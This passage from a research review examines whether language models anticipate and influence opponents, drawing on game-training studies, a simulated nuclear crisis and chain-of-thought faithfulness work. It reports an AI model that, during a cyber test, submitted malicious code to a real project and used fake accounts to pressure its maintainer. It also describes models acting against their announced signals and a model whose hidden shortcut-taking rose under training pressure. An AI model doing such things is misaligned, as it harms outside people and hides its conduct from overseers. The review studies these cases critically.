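The running counts could let the shaper track an opponent. Shapers also cut their cooperation faster against opponents that started out more cooperative. Training could have produced this difference without any one shaper adapting to its opponent during play, because the researchers trained a separate shaper for each kind of opponent and adjusted several training settings to suit the game and opponent. A better test would be to freeze a trained shaper and pair it with a learner it had not trained against, perhaps one that changed its behaviour twice as fast.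 If the shaper sped up or slowed its own defection to suit the new learner, it would have to be using its record of play, and researchers could then look in its activations for an estimate of the learner's habits.

### Training for foresight

ShapeLLM rewards a model for results that come after its opponent has learned. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach with Foresight Policy Optimization, a method that includes the opponent's learning in the formula that adjusts the model's weights.

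The idea is easiest to see in matching pennies. Let x be the probability that Ada shows heads and y the probability that Ben does. Her average payoff is V_A = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and his is V_B = −V_A. Ordinary reinforcement learning moves x in whichever direction raises V_A, as if y were fixed. But Ben is learning too. If he is about to change y by a small step size s times the rate at which V_B rises with y, Ada's choice of x affects what he will learn. Foresight adds a correction for this:

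s × ∂V_A/∂y × ∂²V_B/∂x∂y = s × 2(2x − 1) × (−4) = −8s(2x − 1)

The factor ∂V_A/∂y measures how much Ada's payoff depends on Ben's behaviour. The factor ∂²V_B/∂x∂y measures how much her behaviour changes the direction in which he learns. If she shows heads with probability 0.7, the correction is −3.2s. This pushes her back towards one half, because favouring heads would teach Ben to show tails. Calculating such terms exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation that needs less.

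Two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, were each trained by playing both sides of two conversation games. In the cooperative game, a speaker helps a listener identify an object by naming one feature at a time. Suppose the objects are a blue circle, a blue square and a red square, and the speaker says "blue". A listener who thinks about the speaker can infer that the object is the blue square, since a speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle". The pair earns a higher reward for finishing in fewer turns. In the competitive game, called Taboo, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender wins by guessing the word first.

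Taboo also allows a comparison with MindGames. When Wang and colleagues had o3 play Taboo without special training, it did well as the defender, who interprets what the other player says, but struggled as the attacker, who has to steer the other player into saying something.

The researchers tested whether the training carried over to seven other games, including a guessing game and an auction. The table gives average scores after training on both conversation games. "Examples" means next-token training on sample dialogues, which came before either kind of reinforcement learning.

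| Model | Untrained | Examples only | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

(The untrained figures are averages of the seven scores that Wang and colleagues list for each model. The paper's own averages are 51.9 and 51.5, and the second would make the improvement in Qwen3 look twice as large as it was.)

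Foresight added 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen3 over ordinary reinforcement learning. More than half of Qwen3's gain came from one game, in which players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Still, foresight raised the average in every comparison Wang and colleagues made with ordinary reinforcement learning, including when they trained the models on only one of the two games.

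Wang and colleagues describe the result as "genuine strategic foresight", but they measured how well the models played, not how well they forecast. The training program does the calculation about the other player's learning, and it is no longer present when the finished model plays. The model might have learned to anticipate others, or it might have learned better habits from better training, and the scores do not show which. The researchers could ask the trained models for forecasts and score them separately, as Xie and colleagues did in hide-and-seek. They could also repeat the training with the correction scrambled, to check whether the gain comes from the correction's content or from the added noise.

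### Pressure on a software maintainer

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that influencing the other agent was the way to win. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to influence someone when its task did not call for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that this happened while it was testing the model on a cybersecurity exercise.

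The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

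The fake accounts were useful only for what the maintainer might do on seeing them, since they did nothing to break into the network directly. This was an attempt to influence a person, and nobody had set up a persuasion game in which that was the obvious move. The case is therefore evidence that a recent model can come up with such a tactic as a step towards some other goal.

The attempt is much weaker evidence of how the model came up with the tactic, which has a famous precedent in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. After an engineer discovered malicious code in the tool in 2024, investigators found that several accounts, probably fake, had earlier pressed its maintainer to hand over some control. Many people wrote about the case, and a model trained on what they wrote could have reproduced the tactic. The attempt also failed, so there is no successful forecast of the maintainer's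 behaviour to explain.

It is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the Institute's earlier incident report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

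The beliefs the model wrote down while attacking differed from the ones it gave when asked, which matters for anyone trying to learn about strategy from its reasoning. But a model that mistakes a maintainer for a simulation can still plan how to influence that maintainer, so the mistake doesn't show whether the model was planning.

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their simulations to study why the model overstepped its limits, but the same method could test how it chose its tactics. Researchers could tell the model that the maintainer reads only the code and never sees comments from other accounts, or that an automatic check alone makes the decision. A model that invents supporters because it expects them to sway the maintainer should then stop, while one repeating a familiar pattern might continue.

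## What a model's stated strategy shows

Researchers who credit language models with strategy often quote what the models write about their opponents. In Payne's nuclear crisis simulation, three models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, but that reasoning may not explain what the models did.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of fictional superpowers, one with more nuclear warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

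Each turn has three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
3. In the decision phase, it issues a public signal of what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may be different.

Both sides choose at the same time from 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The models see only a description of each action, but the program gives each one a number between −95 and 1,000. A full-scale conventional assault counts as 80, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and a threat to destroy cities as 850. The side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Nuclear actions also carry a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which replaces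 the chosen action with one that is one to three steps more severe. Only the side that has the accident knows that the escalation was unintended.

The table shows each model's average forecast error, its wins against other models and the average level of its own actions.

| Model | Forecast error | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
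| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

(Payne's text presents the forecast errors as results for open-ended games. But they come from about 650 forecasts, roughly two for each of the 329 turns, so they must cover all 21 games.)

Payne concludes that the models have theory of mind and attempt deception spontaneously. The models' forecasts were often close, and their descriptions of one another largely matched how each played. At low levels of escalation, Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions went beyond what it had announced, and at high levels 60 per cent did. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it, and Claude sometimes described its play that way. In a passage quoted in Payne's essay on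 the simulation, Claude wrote before a large escalation that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that the move "exploits that miscalculation".

### Forecasts without a baseline

An average error of 85 points is hard to interpret because Payne does not report how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. Simple rules can be hard to beat. In the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4's reports of its opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant guess.

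Predicting that an opponent will repeat its last action should also work well in a long, quiet game. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went above 125, so about 80 of its 280 forecasts concerned an opponent that never did anything drastic. Payne has published the full results, so anyone could calculate how this simple rule compares with GPT-5.2's forecasts.

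At one decisive moment, Claude's forecast matched the rule that an opponent will repeat its past moves. Claude and GPT-5.2 were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. By Claude's account, GPT-5.2 had consistently chosen major conventional operations over five turns, and Claude forecast that it would do so again. GPT-5.2 was behind, and it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude could have anticipated the strike by asking what a losing opponent would want on the last turn, but it relied on past moves instead.

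The scale also distorts the average. A model that expects a diplomatic protest (3) and gets a full-scale assault (80) is wrong by 77 points, which is less than the 100-point error of a model that expects a threat to destroy cities (850) and gets a final warning before a nuclear attack (950). Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, so a prediction of artillery exchanges on the border (60) would count as exact even if the result was all-out conventional war (100). Claude's forecasts were exact by this definition 66 per cent of the time.

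Claude forecast best and won most, and Payne offers this as a sign that the models' reasoning affected their play. But with only three models, the rankings for forecasting and winning would match by chance one time in six. A player could also win this game without forecasting. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, so escalating further usually gains ground whatever the opponent does, though it also brings heavier losses and some risk of an accident.

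### Signals and surprises

Claude seems to build trust by keeping its word on small things so that it can break it on large ones. But Payne seems to have grouped the turns by the action Claude took, which can produce a similar pattern by itself. Suppose a player announces a conventional move on 90 turns out of 100 and a nuclear one on the other 10, then changes its mind one time in five, whatever it announced.

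| Announced | Turns | Conventional action | Nuclear action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Nuclear | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Of this player's 74 conventional actions, 72 (97 per cent) matched its announcement, while 18 of its 26 nuclear actions (69 per cent) went beyond it. The player appears honest at low stakes and deceptive at high ones, although it has no plan and is equally unreliable throughout. To rule out the same explanation for Claude, one would have to group the turns by announcement and check whether Claude departed from its announcements more often once its opponent had come to trust it.

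The effect of a false signal also depends on when the opponent sees it. One appendix of Payne's paper describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but another states that each side sees the other's signal only on the following turn. If the second is right, a false signal can't mislead the opponent about the action it accompanies, because the opponent has already moved. It can only affect later turns, when the opponent's prompt includes a record of recent signals and actions.

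In one of Payne's examples, Claude signalled on turn 40, the last of the game, that it would deploy nuclear weapons forward (175), but instead threatened to destroy cities (850). The lie was useless because no later turn remained for the signal to influence. That counts against planning only if Claude knew when its signals would arrive.

The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them, and Payne concludes that the threats mostly failed. But without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without a threat, we cannot tell whether the threats helped, did nothing or made matters worse.

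GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is better evidence that a model was responding to its situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and two of the eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all four open-ended games would be among its six losses is 15 in 495, or about 3 per cent. This suggests that deadlines affected its results, though Payne had no reason to single out this comparison before seeing them.

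Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". This wording could have caused the nuclear attacks even without a deadline. However, GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the two scenarios with milder wording, and it won all four of those games.

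A planner often has good reason to wait until the last turn, as Ada did against tit-for-tat, because the opponent can no longer retaliate. But the models knew that the open-ended games also had a last turn, the 40th. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost ground for all 40 turns and never went beyond a nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 may have acted differently in the games with a deadline because those prompts stressed the deadline and what defeat would mean, rather than because it worked out for itself what the end of a game implies.

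Payne's most dramatic example comes from a game in which GPT-5.2 was trying to save its government from Gemini. For many turns, GPT-5.2 had tended to threaten more than it carried out. Payne credits it with exploiting this reputation for restraint when it struck on turn 19. But GPT-5.2 had honestly signalled the action it chose, an expanded nuclear campaign (725), which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. It also called its action a "matching move" against the nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. A player exploiting an unsuspecting opponent would be more likely to mention that the opponent suspected nothing.

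GPT-5.2's other all-out nuclear attack was also an accident, which occurred after the model chose 950. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post that questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents, takes its title from this count of two accidental attacks to one deliberate one.

Accidents also led to some of the best evidence of theory of mind in the simulation. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably", and considered how to use this. Only GPT-5.2 knew it was an accident, so it was attributing a false belief to its opponent and connecting that belief to its own next move. But in the cases Payne describes, the models took their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression or as a sign of the opponent's character, even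 though accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

### What the prompts asked for

The instructions required each model to assess its opponent, though Payne writes that the models produced these assessments "unprompted". In the reflection phase, each model had to assess how well its opponent predicted its moves and judged its credibility. In the forecast phase it had to make a prediction, and in the decision phase it had to justify its action in light of that prediction. A model following these instructions would write about its opponent's beliefs even if it would not otherwise have considered them.

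Some of the models' language also came from the prompts, which described one country's leader as unpredictable and cunning, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Playing this leader, Gemini wrote on the first turn of one game that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado". Claude, playing the same leader in another game, referred to its "unpredictable reputation" on turn 1, before any of its actions could have created one.

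Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting had primed the models. He had each model play both countries and found that it kept its own style in both roles. Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, and GPT-5.2 never did. The prompts therefore did not dictate how the models played, but the models need not have been planning, because imitators with different training would also have different habits. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human preferences, which would make it such a habit.

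According to Payne, the models were not told to deceive, so they chose when to act against their signals. It is reasonable to call that choice "spontaneous", but the word is a poor description of the forecasts and the remarks about what the opponent was thinking, because the prompts required both.

The goal in the prompt may matter even more than the questions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

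League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them. Panda and Reddie had blamed the training text, pointing to classic books on nuclear strategy and to public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that their threats are believed. Officials' private doubts seldom reach the training text.

A model that always reproduced the most common kind of writing about nuclear crises should have escalated in all three versions of League and Dawson's game. A planner would change its behaviour when its goal changed, but so would a more flexible imitator, because stories about leaders determined to get their way probably end in violence more often than other stories do. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because players described their own moves instead of choosing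 from a menu. They accept that they cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

Other critics doubt that people can learn much about human crises from such games. Panda and Reddie argue that treating a contest between models as a wargame is a category error, because wargames exist to study human judgment. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play as human experts do, partly because they hold no personal grudges and draw on far more information than any person remembers. Payne's simulation partly imitates human memory by keeping a five-turn record of the opponent's moves and a separate record of major betrayals that fades over time. But a model could be quite unlike a human leader and still anticipate its opponent well.

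Matlin and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that no wargame involving language models should inform military planning or policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to checking by others, that the wargame is safe to rely on. One of their concerns is that a language model may both play a country and decide what that country's actions achieve, so a plan could succeed merely by sounding convincing. Payne avoided this problem by using fixed formulas to settle who gained territory.

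Matlin and colleagues do support using open-ended wargames as stress tests to expose models' failures, and Payne's results are useful for this. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games might have concluded that it would rarely use nuclear weapons.

### Explanations in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros had already collected a large set of written strategies from simpler games. In seven tournaments, language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase could gain copies in the next. The models had to explain each of their nearly 32,000 moves.

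After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent depending on the tournament. This changes the best way to play. If a match continues with probability d, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns an average of

3 / (1 − d)

and always defecting earns

5 + d / (1 − d)

If we ignore the 30-round limit, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14 when the chance of ending is 10 per cent. When the chance is 75 per cent, cooperation earns 4 points and defection earns about 5.3.

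Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models played differently as the probability of the match ending changed, and that their explanations often mentioned both the likely length of the match and the opponent's strategy. They argue that the models could not have retrieved the right moves from memory, because the endings were random and some opponents were other language models. They conclude that the written reasoning helped determine the moves.

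The random endings make a memorised sequence of moves less useful. But game theorists have long taught that players have less reason to cooperate when a game is likely to end soon, and a model could apply that rule without working out anything about its current opponent. Ruling out memorised moves therefore doesn't show that a model's written explanation was its reason for choosing a move.

It is also hard to say which explanations involve modelling the opponent, and the two AI systems that coded them disagreed over what counts. In one explanation that Payne and Alloui-Cros print, from the fourth round of a match, a Gemini model noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once. It judged that the opponent would probably defect again and that the match might end soon, so it defected. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether this is opponent modelling, because it predicts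 the opponent's next move from its past moves but does not consider why the opponent had defected.

Gemini's opponent was a program called Generous Tit for Tat, which defects only after the other player has defected and forgives one defection in ten. Both of its defections were therefore replies to Gemini's own.

With a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini could expect four more rounds on average, including the fourth. Suppose it had also defected in round three. If it kept defecting, it would earn an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points a round, or 5.6 in total. If it switched to cooperation for good, it would earn an average of 0.3 in the fourth round but 3 in each round after that, or 9.3 in total.

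Gemini could not have confirmed this from the record, because a program that never forgives would have made the same moves. But its explanation treats the defections as a fact about the opponent and leaves out Gemini's part in causing them. This fits the forecasting hypothesis, in which a player predicts the other's move but ignores its own effect on that move.

### When written reasoning explains an action

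A model can write an explanation before it acts and still act for some other reason. Payne argues that the models in the nuclear simulation could not have been rationalising a decision they had already made, because they wrote their reflections and forecasts first and then received that text when choosing an action. This order allows the text to influence the action, but a model may already be likely to choose a particular action before it writes anything about it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began a line. The models also wrote their private rationales during the decision phase, so for those the order is weaker evidence against rationalisation.

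A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Call the model's own reasoning r and an edited version r′. In the notation for interventions used earlier, the reasoning affects the action if

P(action | do(r)) ≠ P(action | do(r′))

Researchers could test whether a forecast affects a model's choice by changing the forecast from "the opponent will hold back" to "the opponent will attack" and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. If the model still chose the same action, the forecast would have been irrelevant to that choice. Xie and colleagues did something similar. They gave GPT-5.4 beliefs from the wrong matches, and its choices got worse.

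Payne did not edit the reasoning in this way, and the evidence from the games is mixed. Claude explained why it would threaten cities but not destroy them, and it never went further than threats in any game. The explanation may have guided its choices, or training may have produced both the restraint and the explanation. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often recognised that its position was getting worse but still held back. Payne lists this as evidence that a model's behaviour can differ from its reasoning.

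Written reasoning is more likely to explain an answer when the model cannot find the answer without it. In a long calculation, each line produces a number used in the next, so removing a line should make the result wrong. Choosing escalation from a menu of 30 options requires no such calculation, and a model might make the same choice without writing an explanation.

Researchers can also introduce something that influences a model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

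A model can follow a hint without reasoning about it, so these figures may be too pessimistic for problems that require several steps. But they suggest that a sentence in the nuclear simulation's scenario could have pushed a model towards nuclear weapons without appearing in the reasons it gave.

Training can further weaken the connection between a model's stated reasoning and what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

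The explanations in Payne's simulation were part of the models' answers, and developers train models on how their answers sound. When GPT-5.2 chose its expanded nuclear campaign, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and promised to avoid population centres. Choosing 725 over 1,000 was real restraint because it affected the game, but the menu had no option for choosing targets, so the promise to spare civilians had no effect.

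## Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

Researchers who agree on what caused every move a model made could still disagree about whether strategic anticipation is a qualitative step beyond next-token prediction, because "qualitative step" has several meanings. It can mean that developers gave the model a new training objective, that the model performs a new internal computation, that its performance rose suddenly, or that a different description now predicts its behaviour best. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a model when the others are false.

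### A new training objective

A new objective is the easiest of these to establish, because it depends only on what the training program rewards. Developers of reasoning models have already introduced one by adding reinforcement learning to next-token training.

An objective does not determine the computation a network learns. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network looks ahead. The part of the network that selects moves was trained to match how often a search program had examined each move, an objective much like a language model's. This training produced both the look-ahead and a bias toward safe moves that sometimes overrides it. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first partway through the network, but the final output was a different move. When the researchers pushed the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7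 per cent of these puzzles.

Changing the training objective does not guarantee better strategy. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to predict the next token in sample dialogues and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did slightly worse on new games.

### A new internal computation

The claim about computation is that a model represents how its own action would change what the other agent does. In the campfire example, the commander loses 1 point for lighting extra fires and 10 points if attacked. The extra fires cut the chance of an attack from 0.7 to 0.3. A planner needs the probability of an attack under each option, and its choice should depend on the difference between the two.

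Researchers could test this by editing the model's activations. If they raised the probability of an attack with fires lit from 0.3 to above 0.6, a planner should save the wood, because fires would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify burning it. A model that merely associates danger with lighting fires would be even more likely to light them. If the researchers instead raised the probabilities with and without fires by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.9, a planner should keep lighting fires, since they would still cut the chance of an attack by 0.4.

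The closest result comes from chess, where Cruz found that Leela's network can process several lines of play at once, and that corrupting the squares that matter to one line often makes the network choose a different one. The evidence for language models is weaker. When Sobotka and colleagues steered models' beliefs about an opponent, the models' choices often didn't change accordingly. Those opponents also ignored everything the models did, so the models had no influence over them to represent.

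A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied how Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models complete rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, a probe could read the coming rhyme in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, while the others relied on the original rhyme word throughout the second line. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action changes the history on which later decisions depend, so researchers studying a game would also have to let play continue after an edit.

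An agent's behaviour is sometimes enough to show that it has learned a causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that any agent with low regret (one that performs close to optimally) across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally.

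The campfires show the idea behind the proof. Suppose fog will hide the camp with probability f, and the fires have no effect if it does. On average, the fires then reduce the chance of an attack by 0.4 × (1 − f), which is worth 4 × (1 − f) points. Lighting them loses 1 point, so it is worthwhile as long as f is below 0.75. An observer who varies f and sees the commander stop lighting fires at 0.75 can infer that the commander believes the fires cut the risk by 0.4 when there is no fog.

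The theorem requires far more variations than any experiment on language models has tried, and the kind of game matters too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. Playing one-round games well is therefore not evidence that a model represents its influence on others.

A model might acquire a new kind of computation gradually. Hanna and Ameisen found the beginnings of planning mechanisms in Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which did not yet plan reliably. There may be no single point at which a model starts to plan. Planning could still be different from pattern completion, just as long division is a different procedure from remembering the answers, even though children learn it gradually.

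### A sudden rise in performance

Gavin Kader and Dongwoo Lee make the strongest claim of a jump in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They describe strategic reasoning as "virtually absent" in standard models and say it appeared only with reasoning models. They compared three models of each kind on the guessing game, the money request game and a two-person guessing game in which the players have different targets and ranges. For example, one player aims for half of the other's number, while the other aims for one and a half times the first player's. They also tested a version of the ordinary guessing game in which the target is four thirds of the average, which moves the equilibrium from 0 to 100.

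Kader and Lee collected 100 sets of answers from each model and used them to estimate its average number of reasoning steps. Their method assumes that each player expects the others to be a mixture of people who reason less deeply. The first three models in the table are standard and the next three are reasoning models. The human figures come from earlier experiments.

| Player | Two thirds of average | Four thirds of average | Two-person guessing | Money request |
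|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The two-person guessing game supports the claim best. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play it because they got nearly all the preliminary questions about best responses wrong. All three reasoning models did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

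The other games show no clear break between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in the ordinary guessing game, and GPT-4 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in the money request game. Kader and Lee acknowledge that the money request game does not divide the models clearly. People scored 0.00 in the ordinary guessing game (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 1.09), so a low estimate is not good evidence that strategic reasoning is absent.

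When the target was four thirds of the average, five of the six models fell to zero. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had learned mostly from versions of the game in which the numbers go down. If so, familiarity may also partly explain the high scores of reasoning models in the ordinary game.

Standard models also improved with feedback. When playing against copies of themselves, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the equilibrium within ten rounds. This doesn't require deep reasoning, though. If every player guesses two thirds of the previous round's average, their guesses will fall from 50 in the first round to 1.3 in the tenth.

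Kader and Lee limit their claim to standard models trained before the first reasoning models, because later ones may have learned from the reasoning models' output. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, whose results fit this limit, told models that their opponents in the guessing game were human and asked the models to write out their steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated depth of 5.0 without extended thinking and 3.7 with it. DeepSeek V3, a standard model, scored 4.4, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.3. The standard models were clearly capable of several steps, though they were probably not playing better, since most people stop after a few.

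A steady improvement can also look like a jump. Suppose a task needs five correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p⁵, so models with p of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98 succeed about 8%, 59% and 90% of the time. Someone who counted only completed tasks might report that the first model lacked the ability and the second had it, though the second was only more reliable at each step.

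Estimated depth of reasoning can exaggerate a change in a similar way, even though it is not an all-or-nothing score. If a player takes each further step of reasoning with probability c and otherwise stops, the average number of steps is c / (1 − c). A rise in c from about 0.71 to 0.82 would then be enough to move the average from GPT-4's 2.39 steps to o1-preview's 4.42.

After other researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this apparent suddenness can depend on how the models are scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which GPT-3 models seemed to improve abruptly at producing long answers when only a fully correct answer counted, but improved smoothly when the score depended on how many tokens were wrong.

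Some jumps in performance remain when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to rise only once the next-token penalty fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where jumps remain. So a jump may be an artifact of the metric, but each case needs checking.

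To show that strategic reasoning improves in a jump, researchers would need to test many models that differ only slightly from one to the next, ideally versions of one model at successive stages of training, and score each step of reasoning as well as the final answer. A comparison of six models from three companies, sorted into two groups, cannot show whether the improvement is sudden or gradual. The difference between a model that succeeds 8 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 59 per cent of the time still matters to an opponent, whatever caused it.

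### A better description

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a way to ask whether a system has beliefs or a strategy without first looking inside it. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, anyone who plays chess can narrow down a chess computer's next move by assuming that the computer wants to win, though nobody could predict the move by tracing the computer's electrical currents.

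For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Observers can choose whether to use this method, but how well it works is an objective fact. He excludes cases where the method adds nothing to what we already knew, such as predicting that a lectern will not move because it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. On this view, a language model's strategy is real if attributing that strategy to the model predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

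Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a "device", with a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", with a goal that it pursues. They then use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each description given the system's behaviour. In one version, each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability. Tit-for-tat would be classified as a device, because the short rule "copy the last move" predicts everything it does, while the goal of scoring points wrongly predicts that it will defect in the last round. If a player adjusted well to every change of payoffs or opponent, a table of its responses would keep growing, but the same goal would predict them all.

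Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict their behavior. One of their three subjects was Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. They gave nine models transcripts of games, as seen by an ordinary player, and asked 16 questions about whether a certain player was the werewolf. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet at given odds.

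Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some of these questions to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and predicted its other answers from that number. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time across all three subjects, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For these models, the method also worked on kinds of question and whole subjects that it had not been fitted to. It did much worse with weak models, which, for example, tended to act only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

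Predictability rose with general capability, so this evidence suggests that having beliefs is a matter of degree. The evidence also covers only forecasts and single decisions. The study does not test influence, because believing that somebody is the werewolf is different from having a belief about how that person will react to an accusation.

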